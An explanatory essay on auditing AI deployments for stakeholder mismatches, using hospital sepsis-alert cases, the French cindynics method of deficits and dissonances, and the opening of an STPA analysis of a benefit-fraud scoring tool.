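# Auditing AI deployments for mismatches among stakeholders' goals, rules and values

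## Why differences among the people around an AI system can be hazards

An audit for mismatches among stakeholders looks for differences in what the people and organisations around an AI system know, what they want, what they must do and what they refuse to give up. Many of these differences are harmless and some are useful, but others can contribute to an injury or a wrongful refusal even when the software works as its makers intended. The approach comes from safety engineering and the study of industrial disasters. It suits AI because different people usually buy a model, set it up and have to act on its output, and the person with the most at stake often does none of these things.

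Many hospitals, for example, run software that reads patients' electronic records and estimates who is about to get dangerously worse, often from sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that needs early treatment. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes an alert from one of these systems at a hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman had arrived with very low blood pressure. After the alert appeared, the charge nurse, who was running the shift, followed the hospital's protocol and told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a rush of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse repeated the instruction because of the alert, and Hart refused. A physician who overheard them ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding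 fluid.

Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the patient got a slow infusion of fluids instead. The two accounts agree on the dispute but conflict on the treatment, and both seem to be based on what Hart said. The hospital would not discuss the case, but a spokesperson said that AI supports its staff's judgement and does not replace it.

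The episode could have happened with every component working properly. The alert may have accurately reflected the woman's record. The danger came from a protocol that turned the alert into an order and a supervisor who gave that order more weight than what the nurse could see at the bedside.

### Deployments, actors, losses and hazards

A deployment is an AI system in use in a particular setting, together with the people, organisations and procedures around it. Two hospitals that use the same sepsis model therefore have two deployments.

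An actor, which other writers call a "stakeholder", is a person, group or organisation that acts on a deployment or feels its effects. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) reserves "AI actors" for those with an active role, but the wider sense is more useful here because patients can be affected by software they never use. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it under its own authority. In the hospital case, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital also contains several actors. For the *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, researchers at one Boston hospital interviewed the clinicians who receive alerts, the committees that decide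 on new ones, the clinical leads who review requests and the information-systems staff.

A loss is an outcome that at least one actor finds unacceptable. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook*, a manual for finding hazards in engineered systems, has analysts ask what each actor values and is trying to achieve, then restate every answer as a loss. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies this method to a Dutch system that predicts sepsis in premature babies. Besides death or injury of the infant, it lists lost time, damage to the physician's reputation, and loss of patient privacy. The infant bears the injury and the physician bears the damage to reputation, so the people involved may rank these losses differently.

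A hazard, strictly defined, is a state of the whole system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. The handbook's example is a chemical plant releasing toxic material, which is a hazard even if the wind carries the material away from people and nobody is harmed. Under this definition, a leaking valve is only a cause of a hazard, and so are many differences between actors. For example, it is a hazard if staff give large volumes of fluid to patients who cannot clear it, and the disagreement between Hart and the charge nurse is one of the conditions that affect how likely this is. Everyday safety engineering is looser. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the common definition of a hazard as a potential source of harm, which a difference between actors can meet directly. Under either definition, a difference deserves attention only if there is a believable route from it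 to a loss.

The AI Act and ordinary safety engineering both define risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Finding a hazard does not establish its risk, because an analyst can show that a dangerous state is reachable without knowing how often it will occur.

The Act does not define "audit". The closest term it defines is conformity assessment, which demonstrates whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. An audit of a deployment can be broader. It is a structured examination against stated criteria, with enough evidence recorded for someone else to check the findings.

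### Goals, rules and values

A goal is what an actor is trying to achieve. At Duke University's hospital, where a team built a warning system called Sepsis Watch, managers saw the emergency department as the main place to diagnose sepsis. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the department's physicians did not consider sepsis a priority there and complained that the tool hindered their professional discretion. Presumably both groups wanted patients to recover, but they disagreed about where the department should put its effort. *Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's study of the project, describes such a system as breaking social structures that people must repair before the technology can work as intended.

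A rule is what an actor must do, whatever it would prefer. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which takes nurses away from patients already at high risk. (Kaiser replied that it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.)

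A value is something an actor will not trade away. Hart, for example, refused to give a treatment that he thought would injure the patient, even though a protocol and a direct instruction called for it.

Conflicts over goals, rules and values should be kept apart because they call for different remedies. Managers can address a conflict over goals by negotiating or paying for more staff. A conflict over a rule needs somebody with the authority to change the rule, and more training for the nurses will not settle it. A conflict over values may never be resolved, in which case the organisation has to decide in advance who may refuse what. The categories can overlap. For example, privacy may be a value for a baby's parents and a legal rule for the hospital's database manager. A rough test is to ask what the actor would do if the rule disappeared.

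### What a test of the model alone can miss

Researchers usually test a prediction model by comparing its outputs with what happened to real patients. A common measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. It equals the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

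The second version of a widely used sepsis model from Epic, an American health-records company, does well by that measure. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But nurses work with the model's alerts, which depend on the cut-off score that the hospital chooses. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site needed a cut-off of 14 out of 100 and another needed 37, even though every site had first tuned the model on its own past patients. At those cut-offs, only 13% to 26% of the flagged encounters were sepsis, or roughly three to seven false alarms for each true one.

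The choice of what to count matters as much. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, the same Epic model had an AUC of 0.86 when researchers counted each hospital stay once, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction, with about 24 false alerts for each true one. A vendor could quote the first figure while a nurse complains about the second, and both would be correct, yet each would have some reason to think the other unreasonable.

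Accuracy scores also don't measure whether anyone responds to an alert. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) writes that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in 2023. Part of the model's apparent accuracy came from signs in patients' records of what staff already suspected. It reportedly identified 87% of high-risk cases, but 53% when researchers used only data from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture.

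These are partly reasons for better testing, and Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals validate the model locally and silence repeated alerts. But a model can be accurate, stay accurate after deployment and still do harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cancer centre that has been giving radiotherapy to all its end-stage patients. To reduce overtreatment, it will now treat only those whom a model expects to live longest, based on how fast their tumours grow. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn the treatment from the patients it was helping.

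As a hypothetical example, suppose the two groups are equal in size and, with treatment, 60% of slow-tumour patients and 40% of fast-tumour patients survive six months. The model's test score (AUC) is then 0.60. If the centre stops treating the fast-tumour group and survival there drops to 20%, the wider gap between the groups makes it easier for the model to separate survivors from non-survivors. Its AUC rises to about 0.71, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would report an improvement even though fewer patients survive.

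In the paper's notation, $\pi_0$ is the old treatment policy and $\pi_f$ the new one, which treats a patient with features $x$ only if the model's prediction $f(x)$ is above a threshold $\lambda$. With $Y=1$ for survival, the model harms group $x$ if

$$p_f(Y=1 \mid X=x) < p_0(Y=1 \mid X=x)$$

and it is self-fulfilling if $\mathrm{AUC}(\pi_f) \geq \mathrm{AUC}(\pi_0)$. van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that both can hold at once. Their setting is a simple one, with two patient groups and an old policy that treated everyone alike, and the proof does not establish how common such cases are. It does show that accuracy cannot rule them out, because the harm depends on the treatment policy that the hospital attaches to the prediction.

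Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that good scores for accuracy, fairness or robustness are necessary but describe only a component. Accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification, because safety depends on how the parts and the people interact. Much AI safety testing has the same limit. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) notes that most evaluations test a model's responses but leave out the users and the setting, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) concludes that benchmarks are an incomplete and unreliable basis for judging a deployment.

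A hazard can form between actors even when each one's part looks defensible. For example, a vendor sells a sepsis alert as advice, and the hospital, wanting fast treatment, writes a protocol that requires staff to act on it. The software is then effectively controlling the clinicians, as Rismani and colleagues observe of their Dutch case. The nurses now carry out orders they used to weigh up, and the patient may not know that software had any part in the decision.

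A regulator may not see that the model's advice has become compulsory either. The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's documents and sales material, although it also has a category for reasonably foreseeable misuse. The US Food and Drug Administration regards AI early-warning scores as medical devices, yet it had cleared only two general ones by October 2024, according to *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. Retesting the model would not reveal the change, because the model is the same as before.

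### Useful disagreement and dangerous agreement

The people around an AI system need not agree. The dispute in Nevada brought the physician over. Dobbe and colleagues treat dissent as a form of feedback that challenges the consensus about what a system should do.

A similar problem developed more slowly at UC Davis Health in California, which in 2023 introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked patients' vital signs, in a bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, told Scientific American that leaders had few clear answers when nurses asked how the device would work on different body types and how fast they should respond. When told that it could help detect strokes caused by bleeding, she objected that heart rate, temperature and breathing change late in such a stroke, and that the device did not track earlier signs such as slurred speech. She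 felt that leaders took the questions as resistance to technology. After about a year UC Davis dropped the device, saying that its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. That does not prove every objection right, but the nurses had been questioning the device's usefulness, which was the reason UC Davis gave for dropping it.

Staff can be wrong too. Mirugwe reports that TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, reduced deaths from sepsis in a trial at several hospitals. A nurse who dismissed its alerts out of habit would deprive patients of that benefit. So a disagreement is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show which side is wrong.

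Agreement can be more hazardous than disagreement, since nobody has a reason to look for a problem. Kroll and colleagues cite the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. People discounted the incidents because they were overconfident in the design and because operators and regulators assessed the risks poorly. Kroll and colleagues also cite a model that US health systems used to allocate extra care, which used patients' past costs to measure their medical need. Black patients had lower costs than white patients who were equally ill, so the model underestimated their needs. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see the problem with using costs as the measure. An auditor who only compared the actors with one another could miss a mistake they all shared, and would need an outside standard to compare them with.

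In the Challenger space shuttle disaster, by contrast, people differed in what they knew. Before the launch in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that the rubber seals could fail, but the organisation never brought that knowledge together and acted on it. This difference led to harm because no one's objection stopped the launch.

### The question and the evidence

Safety engineers already have ways to look for hazards in whole systems. The best known in this context is STPA, in which analysts map who controls what and look for ways that control could go wrong. In cindynics, a French school of danger analysis, analysts compare the actors themselves. It is not obvious whether an explicit search for differences among actors finds hazards that established methods miss, or how much extra work it takes. An STPA analyst already asks stakeholders what they value and looks for mistaken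 beliefs, so the extra search could require long interviews and yield only a few findings, which the analyst would have made anyway.

Theory can show how a difference could lead to harm and where each method would look for it, but not how often this happens. Analyses of past accidents can show that such differences were present before real losses, though their weakness is that the analysts already knew the outcome. Trials on AI systems provide more direct evidence because they can show what people find when they apply a method to a system and how much work it takes. Two analyses of the October 2023 collision between a Cruise robotaxi and a pedestrian can show what conclusions two methods lead to from the same facts, but a single case cannot establish which method is better in general. Field studies of audits can show whether auditors get the access they need and whether organisations change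 anything after reading the findings.

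## How cindynics describes danger

Cindynics grew out of a series of disasters in the 1970s and 1980s, including the chemical accidents at Seveso and Bhopal, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the loss of the Challenger. Early in 1987, Georges-Yves Kervern, who chaired an association of French executives, brought together specialists from the chemical, nuclear, aviation and oil industries. Their meetings led to a conference at UNESCO in Paris on 7 and 8 December that year. According to ISTE's *Cindyniques, la science du danger*, a 2022 book by a working group of French risk specialists, 1,475 people from 13 countries and 320 companies attended. The field took its name from *kindunos*, the Greek word for danger.

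An institute for cindynics opened in Paris in January 1990. Kervern set out the theory in *L'archipel du danger* (1991), with a colleague named Rubise, and in *Éléments fondamentaux des cindyniques* (1995). Hypergeo's *Cindynique*, an encyclopedia entry for geographers, credits the 1995 book with making the term popular. Several French universities and engineering schools taught cindynics for a time, but interest then declined. O'Reilly's *Perspectives*, a chapter from the English edition of the 2022 book, attributes the subject's difficulties to an unfamiliar vocabulary and to French habits of thought. Two French institutes have been reviving the subject since 2012. One of them, the Institut pour la maîtrise des risques, hosted the working group, which met on five afternoons a year between 2013 and 2017. Its members tried to approach cindynics as someone who wanted to use it but did not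 know how, and recorded where they got stuck.

Kervern's team thought that the usual definition of risk, which uses only probability and severity, left too much out. Broken equipment and operators' mistakes did not fully explain the accidents they studied. The organisations had been weak before anything went wrong, and the team compared them to a body with a poor immune system. *Cindynic concepts* (Planchette, 2014) makes the same comparison by quoting the psychologist James Reason, who wrote that every complex system contains latent failures, much as a body contains pathogens. A cindynic analyst therefore examines the situation first, and then the event that might set off an accident. The analyst also uses "danger" more broadly than "hazard", to mean the tendency of the whole situation, including what people believe and want, to end badly.

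The 2022 book adds another argument for the approach. The rate of fatal accidents on scheduled airline flights fell from 1987 until about 2003 and then levelled off. The book interprets this as a sign that technical improvements have reached their limit and that the remaining causes lie in how people organise work. That may be right, but a steady accident rate in one industry does not show what causes the remaining accidents.

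### Five dimensions

The central tool is a grid that describes each actor on five dimensions. O'Reilly's *The Usefulness of Cindynics Tools*, another chapter of the English edition, gives the analyst questions for each dimension. The table below puts them in plain words, with an example from a hospital that uses a sepsis alert.

| Dimension | What the analyst asks about the actor | Hospital example |
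|---|---|---|
| Data | What does this actor know? | The patient's blood pressure is very low |
| Models | How does it explain the facts and predict what comes next? | Low pressure and a high score mean sepsis |
| Goals | What is it trying to achieve? | Treat sepsis within the hour |
| Rules | What must it do, or not do? | Start fluids after an alert |
| Values | What will it not trade away? | Never knowingly harm a patient |

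The dispute in Nevada showed how goals, rules and values can differ. Data and models are easier to confuse. Two nurses who read the same blood pressure but disagree about what it means have the same data and different models. If only one of them has noticed a dialysis catheter, their data differ, and telling the other nurse about it may end the dispute. Telling her would not help if she had already seen it and thought giving fluids was safe anyway.

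Kervern called the grid the "hyperspace of danger", but it is closer to a structured questionnaire. Its entries are sentences, so they have no coordinates and nobody can measure how far apart they are. The dimensions also overlap, since what a person wants affects which facts that person looks for. In a 2003 article, *Acquis, tendances et perspectives d'une science des dangers*, Franck Guarnieri of the École des Mines de Paris pointed out that the grid resembles an earlier model by the management scholar Ian Mitroff, who described an organisation's culture as layers of an onion.

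Sorting facts into the five boxes is harder than it looks in the table. In the working group's midway survey, four of the ten members who replied reported great difficulty deciding where information belonged, and the group wondered whether the job needed an expert. An entry such as "we treat sepsis fast here" could be a goal, an unwritten rule or a value. The choice of box matters less for an audit than it might seem, as long as the analyst records the fact somewhere. It matters more when two analysts compare results, because they may have found the same problem and put it in different boxes.

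### Deficits and dissonances

Analysts use the grid to look for deficits and dissonances. A deficit is a gap between what an actor has on one dimension and what a stated benchmark requires. A dissonance exists when two actors differ on the same dimension in a way that can contribute to harm. *Emergence et histoire des cindyniques* (Kervern, 2005) describes deficits as gaps and dissonances as tensions.

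He took the word "dissonance" from the psychologist Leon Festinger, who used it for a conflict between two things that one person knows or believes. According to the summary of Festinger's theory in *Computational Modeling in Applied Problems*, people find this conflict uncomfortable and try to reduce it by filtering out information that would make it worse. *Type Indeterminacy* gives the example of people who take jobs in risky industries such as nuclear power. They can usually estimate the risks correctly before they start, but afterwards many decide that there is no danger and neglect the safety rules.

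Kervern kept the idea that a conflict between beliefs can be dangerous, but applied it to relations between groups instead of to one person's mind. Festinger's mechanism, in which discomfort pushes a person to resolve the conflict, does not carry over. Two organisations can hold contradictory beliefs for years without anybody feeling uncomfortable, because neither knows what the other believes. For example, a vendor that regards its alert as advice and a hospital that treats it as an order may never discuss the difference. Since discomfort will not reveal such a difference, there is good reason to send someone to look for it.

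Other safety researchers use "dissonance" more narrowly. In *Can dissonance engineering improve risk analysis of human–machine systems?*, Vanderhaegen and Carsten (2017) define dissonances as conflicts between pieces of knowledge, which would leave out most conflicts over goals and values. They list cindynics separately, as a way to handle organisational dangers.

A little notation, which is not Kervern's, shows how deficits and dissonances are related. Let $g_{a,k}$ be what actor $a$ has on dimension $k$, and $b_{a,k}$ what the benchmark says it should have. Actor $a$ has a deficit if

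$$g_{a,k} \neq b_{a,k}$$

and actors $a$ and $c$ differ if

$$g_{a,k} \neq g_{c,k}.$$

The difference counts as a dissonance only if there is also a believable route from it to a loss.

If the same benchmark applies to two actors and they differ, at least one of them has a deficit. An analyst can therefore find a problem by comparing the two, without knowing which is wrong. But if both make the same mistake, such as using past costs to measure medical need, the analyst can find it only by comparing them with the benchmark. Different benchmarks can also apply to different actors. A surgeon and a pharmacist, for example, need to know different things, so they can differ without either having a deficit.

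Some deficits belong to a whole organisation. Kervern's colleagues studied past accidents and listed ten of these, which they called systemic deficits. Four are cultural: a belief in one's own infallibility, a habit of oversimplifying, a failure to communicate, and an inward-looking attitude that French authors call *nombrilisme* (navel-gazing). The two organisational deficits are putting production ahead of safety and spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody holds it. The four management deficits are not learning from experience, having no cindynic procedure, knowing too little about the risks, and not preparing for a crisis.

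Homès, in *Hyper-space of danger and its application to software risks*, illustrates them with cases from French software companies. In his example of infallibility, sales staff assure a customer that the company has the right specialists, and the company then picks an engineer and arranges a few days of training. In another case, a faulty program at a bank destroyed each backup tape it was supposed to restore. The operators made the damage much worse by following the procedure, which was to try the previous day's tape and then the one before that. When they asked for the last copies, which were in a safe, the head of IT refused to release them and so saved the accounts of hundreds of thousands of customers.

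Homès also assigns each of the ten deficits to dimensions of the grid. Four fall under more than one dimension, and failure to communicate falls under three. Homès puts lack of training in risks under values, although most people would probably look for it under data or models. The working group was evidently not alone in finding sorting difficult.

The list has two other weaknesses. An organisation that has never heard of cindynics has a deficit by definition, however safe it is, because it has no cindynic procedure. The list also comes from organisations that had accidents. Blurred responsibility and pressure to produce are common, and a study of disasters alone cannot show how many organisations have the same failings and never have an accident. The ten deficits are useful prompts for an interviewer, but finding seven in one hospital and three in another does not show that the first is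 more dangerous.

### The seven axioms and the tendency to go wrong

Kervern based the theory on seven axioms, which he adapted from work on complex systems by Herbert Simon, Jean-Louis Le Moigne and Edgar Morin. In plain words, they are:

1. Relativity: how an actor sees danger depends on its position in the situation, and the analyst has to state the limits of that situation in time, space and networks of actors.
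2. Convention: measures of risk are agreements among actors.
3. Purpose: actors' goals naturally conflict, and organising the actors means bringing those goals into the open and ranking them.
4. Ambiguity: perceptions and estimates of danger are open to ambiguity about data, models, goals, rules and values.
5. Transformation: incidents, accidents and disasters expose these ambiguities and change the situation.
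6. Crisis: a crisis is a breakdown in the organisation of the actors, and the antidote is to organise them again quickly.
7. Poison and remedy: everything an actor does has one effect that reduces danger and another that produces it.

Guarnieri admits that the cindynic axioms lack the force of axioms in mathematics, which are the starting points for proofs. He still regards them as the basis for a system of inference and says that everyone understands them in the same way. His own summary casts doubt on this, because his axiom of ambiguity differs from Kervern's. Kervern's axiom says that people's views of a danger can be unclear on any of the five dimensions. Guarnieri's version is about the grid itself, and says that an observer will find it hard to separate a situation into the five dimensions at all.

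It is also hard to see what the axioms imply about a particular hospital, or what observation would refute most of them. They are more useful as maxims. The relativity axiom is a reason to state whose viewpoint an analysis takes and where the analysis stops. The axiom about poison and remedy is a reason to ask what new harm each proposed safeguard could do, a question people tend not to ask when they have just invented one.

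The theory's main claim about danger itself comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper used "propensity" for the tendency of a whole set-up to produce a certain outcome. A loaded die has a propensity to land on six, and this depends on how somebody throws it and on the surface it lands on as well as on the die. Kervern regards danger in the same way, as a property of a situation and not of any single component. He describes the propensity as a function whose parameters are the deficits and dissonances. Writing $D$ for the deficits in a situation and $\Delta$ for the dissonances, again in notation added here, this amounts to

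$$\text{propensity to end badly} = f(D, \Delta).$$

Kervern's paper does not define $f$, so the formula is less informative than it looks. According to Kervern, more dissonances do not always mean more danger, because dissonances produce danger but can also help people think about a dangerous situation and make it safer. The nurses' dispute in Nevada, which brought over a physician, fits this. So $f$ can rise or fall when a dissonance appears, and a count of dissonances cannot serve as a danger score.

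O'Reilly's *The Usefulness of the Cindynics Approach and Method* defines propensity more loosely, as an inherent tendency to change in everything that can lead to a good or a bad outcome. This definition is hard to dispute, but it gives an analyst even less to measure.

### From interviews to two matrices

The analyst begins by drawing a boundary around the situation, which means choosing a period, a geographical area and a set of actors, and describing the context. Planchette includes the situation's history in the boundary, since a rule that looks strange today may be a response to an accident ten years ago. The boundary affects the rest of the analysis. For example, if an analysis of a sepsis alert covers only the night shift, it will miss the meeting where managers decided to buy the alert.

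The next step uses interviews and documents. The working group borrowed grounded theory from sociology, in which researchers build their categories from the material they collect rather than start with a hypothesis to test. They go over the same interviews several times as their understanding changes. Interviews matter because manuals describe official procedure, which can be quite different from what people do.

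The analyst then fills in one grid for each actor. The ISTE book separates three levels of description: the whole organisation, groups of actors, and individuals. The ten systemic deficits belong to the first level. The analyst can check even a single grid for entries that conflict. For example, a hospital may say that it values clinical judgement but have a rule that leaves no room for it.

The analyst builds two matrices from the grids. The deficit matrix compares each actor with a benchmark on each dimension, and the dissonance matrix compares the actors with one another. Decision-makers use both to see where the gaps and conflicts are, then judge for themselves which are worth fixing, because the method has no formula for that choice.

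### A hospital alert with five actors

The following case is an illustration, not a published cindynic analysis. The hospital is imaginary but resembles the one in Nevada, with some details added. The boundary runs from the purchase of a sepsis alert to the end of the alert's first year in the emergency department. The five actors are the vendor, the hospital's managers, a charge nurse, a bedside nurse, and a patient whose kidneys are failing.

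Five actors make $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$ pairs. With five dimensions for each pair, the dissonance matrix has 50 cells. (This way of counting is added for the example.) The deficit matrix has another 25, one for each actor on each dimension. The table includes six of these cells. For $n$ actors, the dissonance matrix has $5n(n-1)/2$ cells, so adding the physician would bring it to 75, and ten actors would need 225. Most cells will be empty or uninteresting, but somebody has to check them to find out.

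| Actors | Dimension | What each has | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor and managers | Models | Vendor: a high score is a reason to examine the patient. Managers: it is a reason to treat. | Dangerous, because nobody has tested the score as a trigger for treatment |
| Charge nurse and bedside nurse | Data | Charge nurse: the alert and the blood pressure. Bedside nurse: these and the dialysis catheter. | Dangerous if the charge nurse decides alone |
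| Managers and bedside nurse | Rules | Managers: start fluids after an alert. Bedside nurse: withhold a treatment that would harm the patient. | Dangerous, because no rule settles which comes first |
| Charge nurse and bedside nurse | Goals | Charge nurse: keep the whole department running. Bedside nurse: look after four patients. | Harmless |
| Bedside nurse and patient | Data | Nurse: what the record shows. Patient: she missed her last dialysis session. | Unknown until someone asks her |
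| Managers and patient | Values | Managers: no death from untreated sepsis. Patient: no treatment without an explanation. | Manageable if staff have time to talk to her |

The two nurses' goals differ because their jobs do. A charge nurse who cared only about one patient would neglect the others, and a bedside nurse who worried about the whole department would have less attention for her four patients. Giving them identical goals would probably make the department worse. The difference could become dangerous on a short-staffed night, when the charge nurse has a reason to end arguments quickly, so the assessment holds only for the conditions the analyst looked at.

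Their difference in data, however, can lead directly to the injury that Hart feared in Nevada, where the charge nurse follows the protocol and orders fluids without knowing about the catheter. Nurses often know different things, and this usually does no harm because they talk, but here the protocol gives the decision to the person who knows less. The danger comes from a difference in data combined with a difference over rules, so an analyst who assessed each cell separately could underrate both. Kervern does combine dimensions for some purposes. For instance, he places an organisation's learning from experience where data and models meet, and the exercise of authority where rules and values meet.

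Now suppose that all five actors believe the alert works as well for dialysis patients as for anyone else, and that no one has ever checked. Every cell for this belief in the dissonance matrix is empty. The deficit matrix would show the problem only if the analyst had chosen a benchmark such as "the hospital has tested the alert on the kinds of patients it treats". Two of the systemic deficits, the belief in infallibility and diluted responsibility, could prompt the analyst to choose it. Responsibility is diluted here because the vendor can say that clinicians decide, the managers can say the vendor tested the product, and the charge nurse can say she followed the protocol.

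Several changes would help. The managers could rewrite the protocol so that an alert requires an examination, including a kidney check, rather than treatment. The software could display a patient's dialysis status beside the score. The hospital could also let any nurse pause the fluids while calling a physician. Under the axiom about poison and remedy, each change should be checked for new dangers. An extra examination takes minutes that a patient with sepsis may not have, and a nurse tired of false alarms could pause treatment out of habit. A hospital might accept the delay for patients with failing kidneys and keep the fast protocol for everyone else.

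The example shows how the method works but does not show how well it works. It starts from an incident that somebody had already noticed, so the catheter was certain to appear in the table. An analyst working before the incident would have had to think to ask what a charge nurse does not see.

### Benchmarks, measurement and the charge of weak foundations

Every deficit depends on a benchmark, so whoever chooses the benchmarks has considerable control over the findings. Two analyses of the imaginary hospital could follow the method correctly and still disagree about who has the deficit. If the managers choose the benchmarks, they may make the protocol the standard for rules, and a nurse who refuses to start fluids then has a deficit. If the standard is good kidney care, the deficit belongs to the managers who wrote the protocol.

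This worry is also practical. When the working group attempted a preventive study, it planned to compare the situation with one that the study's sponsors considered satisfactory. That is reasonable for a consultant helping a client reach its own targets, but in an audit it would let the organisation under examination set the standard it is judged by. Kervern's definition does not settle which standard to use, because it allows either an ideal or a benchmark, and the level that similar hospitals reach may be far below the ideal.

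The axiom of relativity holds that every view of danger depends on the viewer's position, so the benchmark for a deficit must come from some position too. An analyst can make the benchmark less arbitrary by recording, for every deficit, what it was, where it came from and who chose it. Outside standards are available for some entries, such as laws for rules, test results for models and the patient's record for data. Goals and values often have no comparable standard, so a claimed deficit in them may simply be a disagreement between the analyst and the actor. Recording it as a dissonance, with the analyst or the sponsor as one of the parties, would be more honest.

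Sometimes no adequate benchmark exists yet. Kervern calls this "epistemic ambiguity", a term he borrows from Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a Stanford professor who had to model earthquakes when experts considered the available models out of date. He also cites the mad cow disease crisis, when officials had to make decisions while the causes of the disease were largely unexplained. In such cases an analyst can record that nobody knows, but cannot say how far any actor falls short.

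Measuring the propensity would be harder still. Popper's die can be thrown a thousand times, but a hospital's situation changes after every accident, as the axiom of transformation implies. Researchers could instead study many hospitals and test whether those with certain deficits and dissonances have more accidents. But the small example above has 75 cells, and a common rule of thumb in medical statistics is to have about ten events for each factor in a model. Treating each cell as a factor would therefore require roughly 750 serious injuries at comparable hospitals, all with grids that analysts had filled in beforehand and in the same way. A much shorter list of factors might be testable. Until somebody runs such a test, "propensity" is a way of thinking about danger rather than a quantity. Even the preface to the 2022 book calls for the method to become more quantitative.

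Whether cindynics can find dangers in advance is less clear than its supporters suggest. O'Reilly's *Cindynics, The Science of Danger*, the conclusion of the English edition, presents the method as no longer limited to investigations after a disaster. The nearest thing to a test in the book's foreword is the working group's attempt at prevention, which failed. The group chose a case that had problems but had not yet led to an accident. It could not get enough information to describe the context, struggled to decide which networks of actors to include, and ran out of time before it could study the deficits and dissonances. Its members concluded that they would have needed to interview the people involved. The group met on five afternoons a year and may have lacked the time and access that a paid auditor would have, so the method could still work in advance. But the group's experience suggests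 that interviews account for much of the cost.

The best-known criticism of cindynics came from Patrick Peretti-Watel, a French sociologist and statistician. In *Sociologie du risque* he questions the supposedly objective categories that experts use to label people and behaviour as risky. Guarnieri cites Peretti-Watel's 2001 book *La société du risque* for the objections that early cindynic statements lacked a sound basis in the theory of knowledge and used far too many invented words, and that it was doubtful how scientific the project could be.

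In his reply, Guarnieri concedes much of the criticism. He sets aside the complaint about vocabulary, though he too sees no point in calling the calculation of probabilities "cindynometry". He considers the question about scientific scope fair and accepts that cindynics has no subject matter of its own. He gives the example of the 2001 explosion at the AZF chemical factory in Toulouse. One researcher may study why a material suddenly became explosive, and another how citizens take part in decisions about the safety of their area. Both are studying danger, but they ask different questions and use different methods. Guarnieri argues that a discipline can be defined by its aims, as engineering is, and that the criticism is a reason to make cindynics more rigorous rather than abandon it.

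The comparison with engineering is fair, but people trust engineering because bridges stay up, whatever philosophers think of its foundations. If cindynics is to be judged by its purpose, its supporters need to show that analysts who use it find dangers that others miss, or find them sooner. Guarnieri made part of this point in 2003, when he wrote that the field had to develop some power to predict, not just describe accidents afterwards. He hoped to achieve this with a mathematical theory based on how physicists describe particles that nobody can observe directly, and he admitted that readers might find the idea fanciful. The main obstacle, he wrote, was that nobody had yet found a way to define a "situation" precisely enough. The working group had a similar problem a decade later, when it could not decide which actors to include.

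## How STPA and other systems-safety methods find hazards

The cindynic working group had trouble deciding which actors to include. Engineers who use STPA start more narrowly, by asking who controls what. This question comes from STAMP, an accident model that Nancy Leveson of MIT presented in 2004. Leveson argued that new technology was changing how accidents happen, and that engineers needed explanations that went beyond blame and included social and organisational structures.

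Older methods mostly trace an accident back through a chain of failures. For example, moisture gets into a tank, the metal corrodes, the tank bursts and fragments hit somebody. An engineer can break the chain with a better coating or a protective wall. This approach works less well for software. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. This was normal behaviour, but the software requirements did not cover it, so the software shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface even though no component had failed.

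STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents happen. It treats safety as a property of the whole system. People and machines have to keep the system within certain limits, which Leveson calls constraints, and accidents happen when their control is inadequate. Control includes physical devices, such as a valve that regulates pressure, but also training courses, laws and insurance premiums, which can control what people do. Analysts apply STAMP before an accident with STPA and after one with CAST.

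### STPA's four steps on a benefit-fraud tool

This illustration uses invented numbers. A benefits agency pays housing benefit on 10,000 claims. It buys an AI tool that scores each claim for signs of fraud and ranks the claims, and investigators check the top 500. An investigator can suspend payment during a check, and the claimant has 14 days to send documents.

Suppose that 200 of the claims are fraudulent and that 120 of these are in the top 500. The tool is then quite good, since 500 claims picked at random would contain about 10 fraudulent ones. But the other 380 claims on the list, or 76% of it, come from honest people, all of whom we assume are entitled to their money.

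**Losses and hazards.** The analyst first turns the stakeholders' values and goals into losses. For the benefits tool, these could be:

- L-1: An entitled claimant loses money needed for rent or food.
- L-2: The public loses money to fraud.
- L-3: A claimant loses fair treatment.

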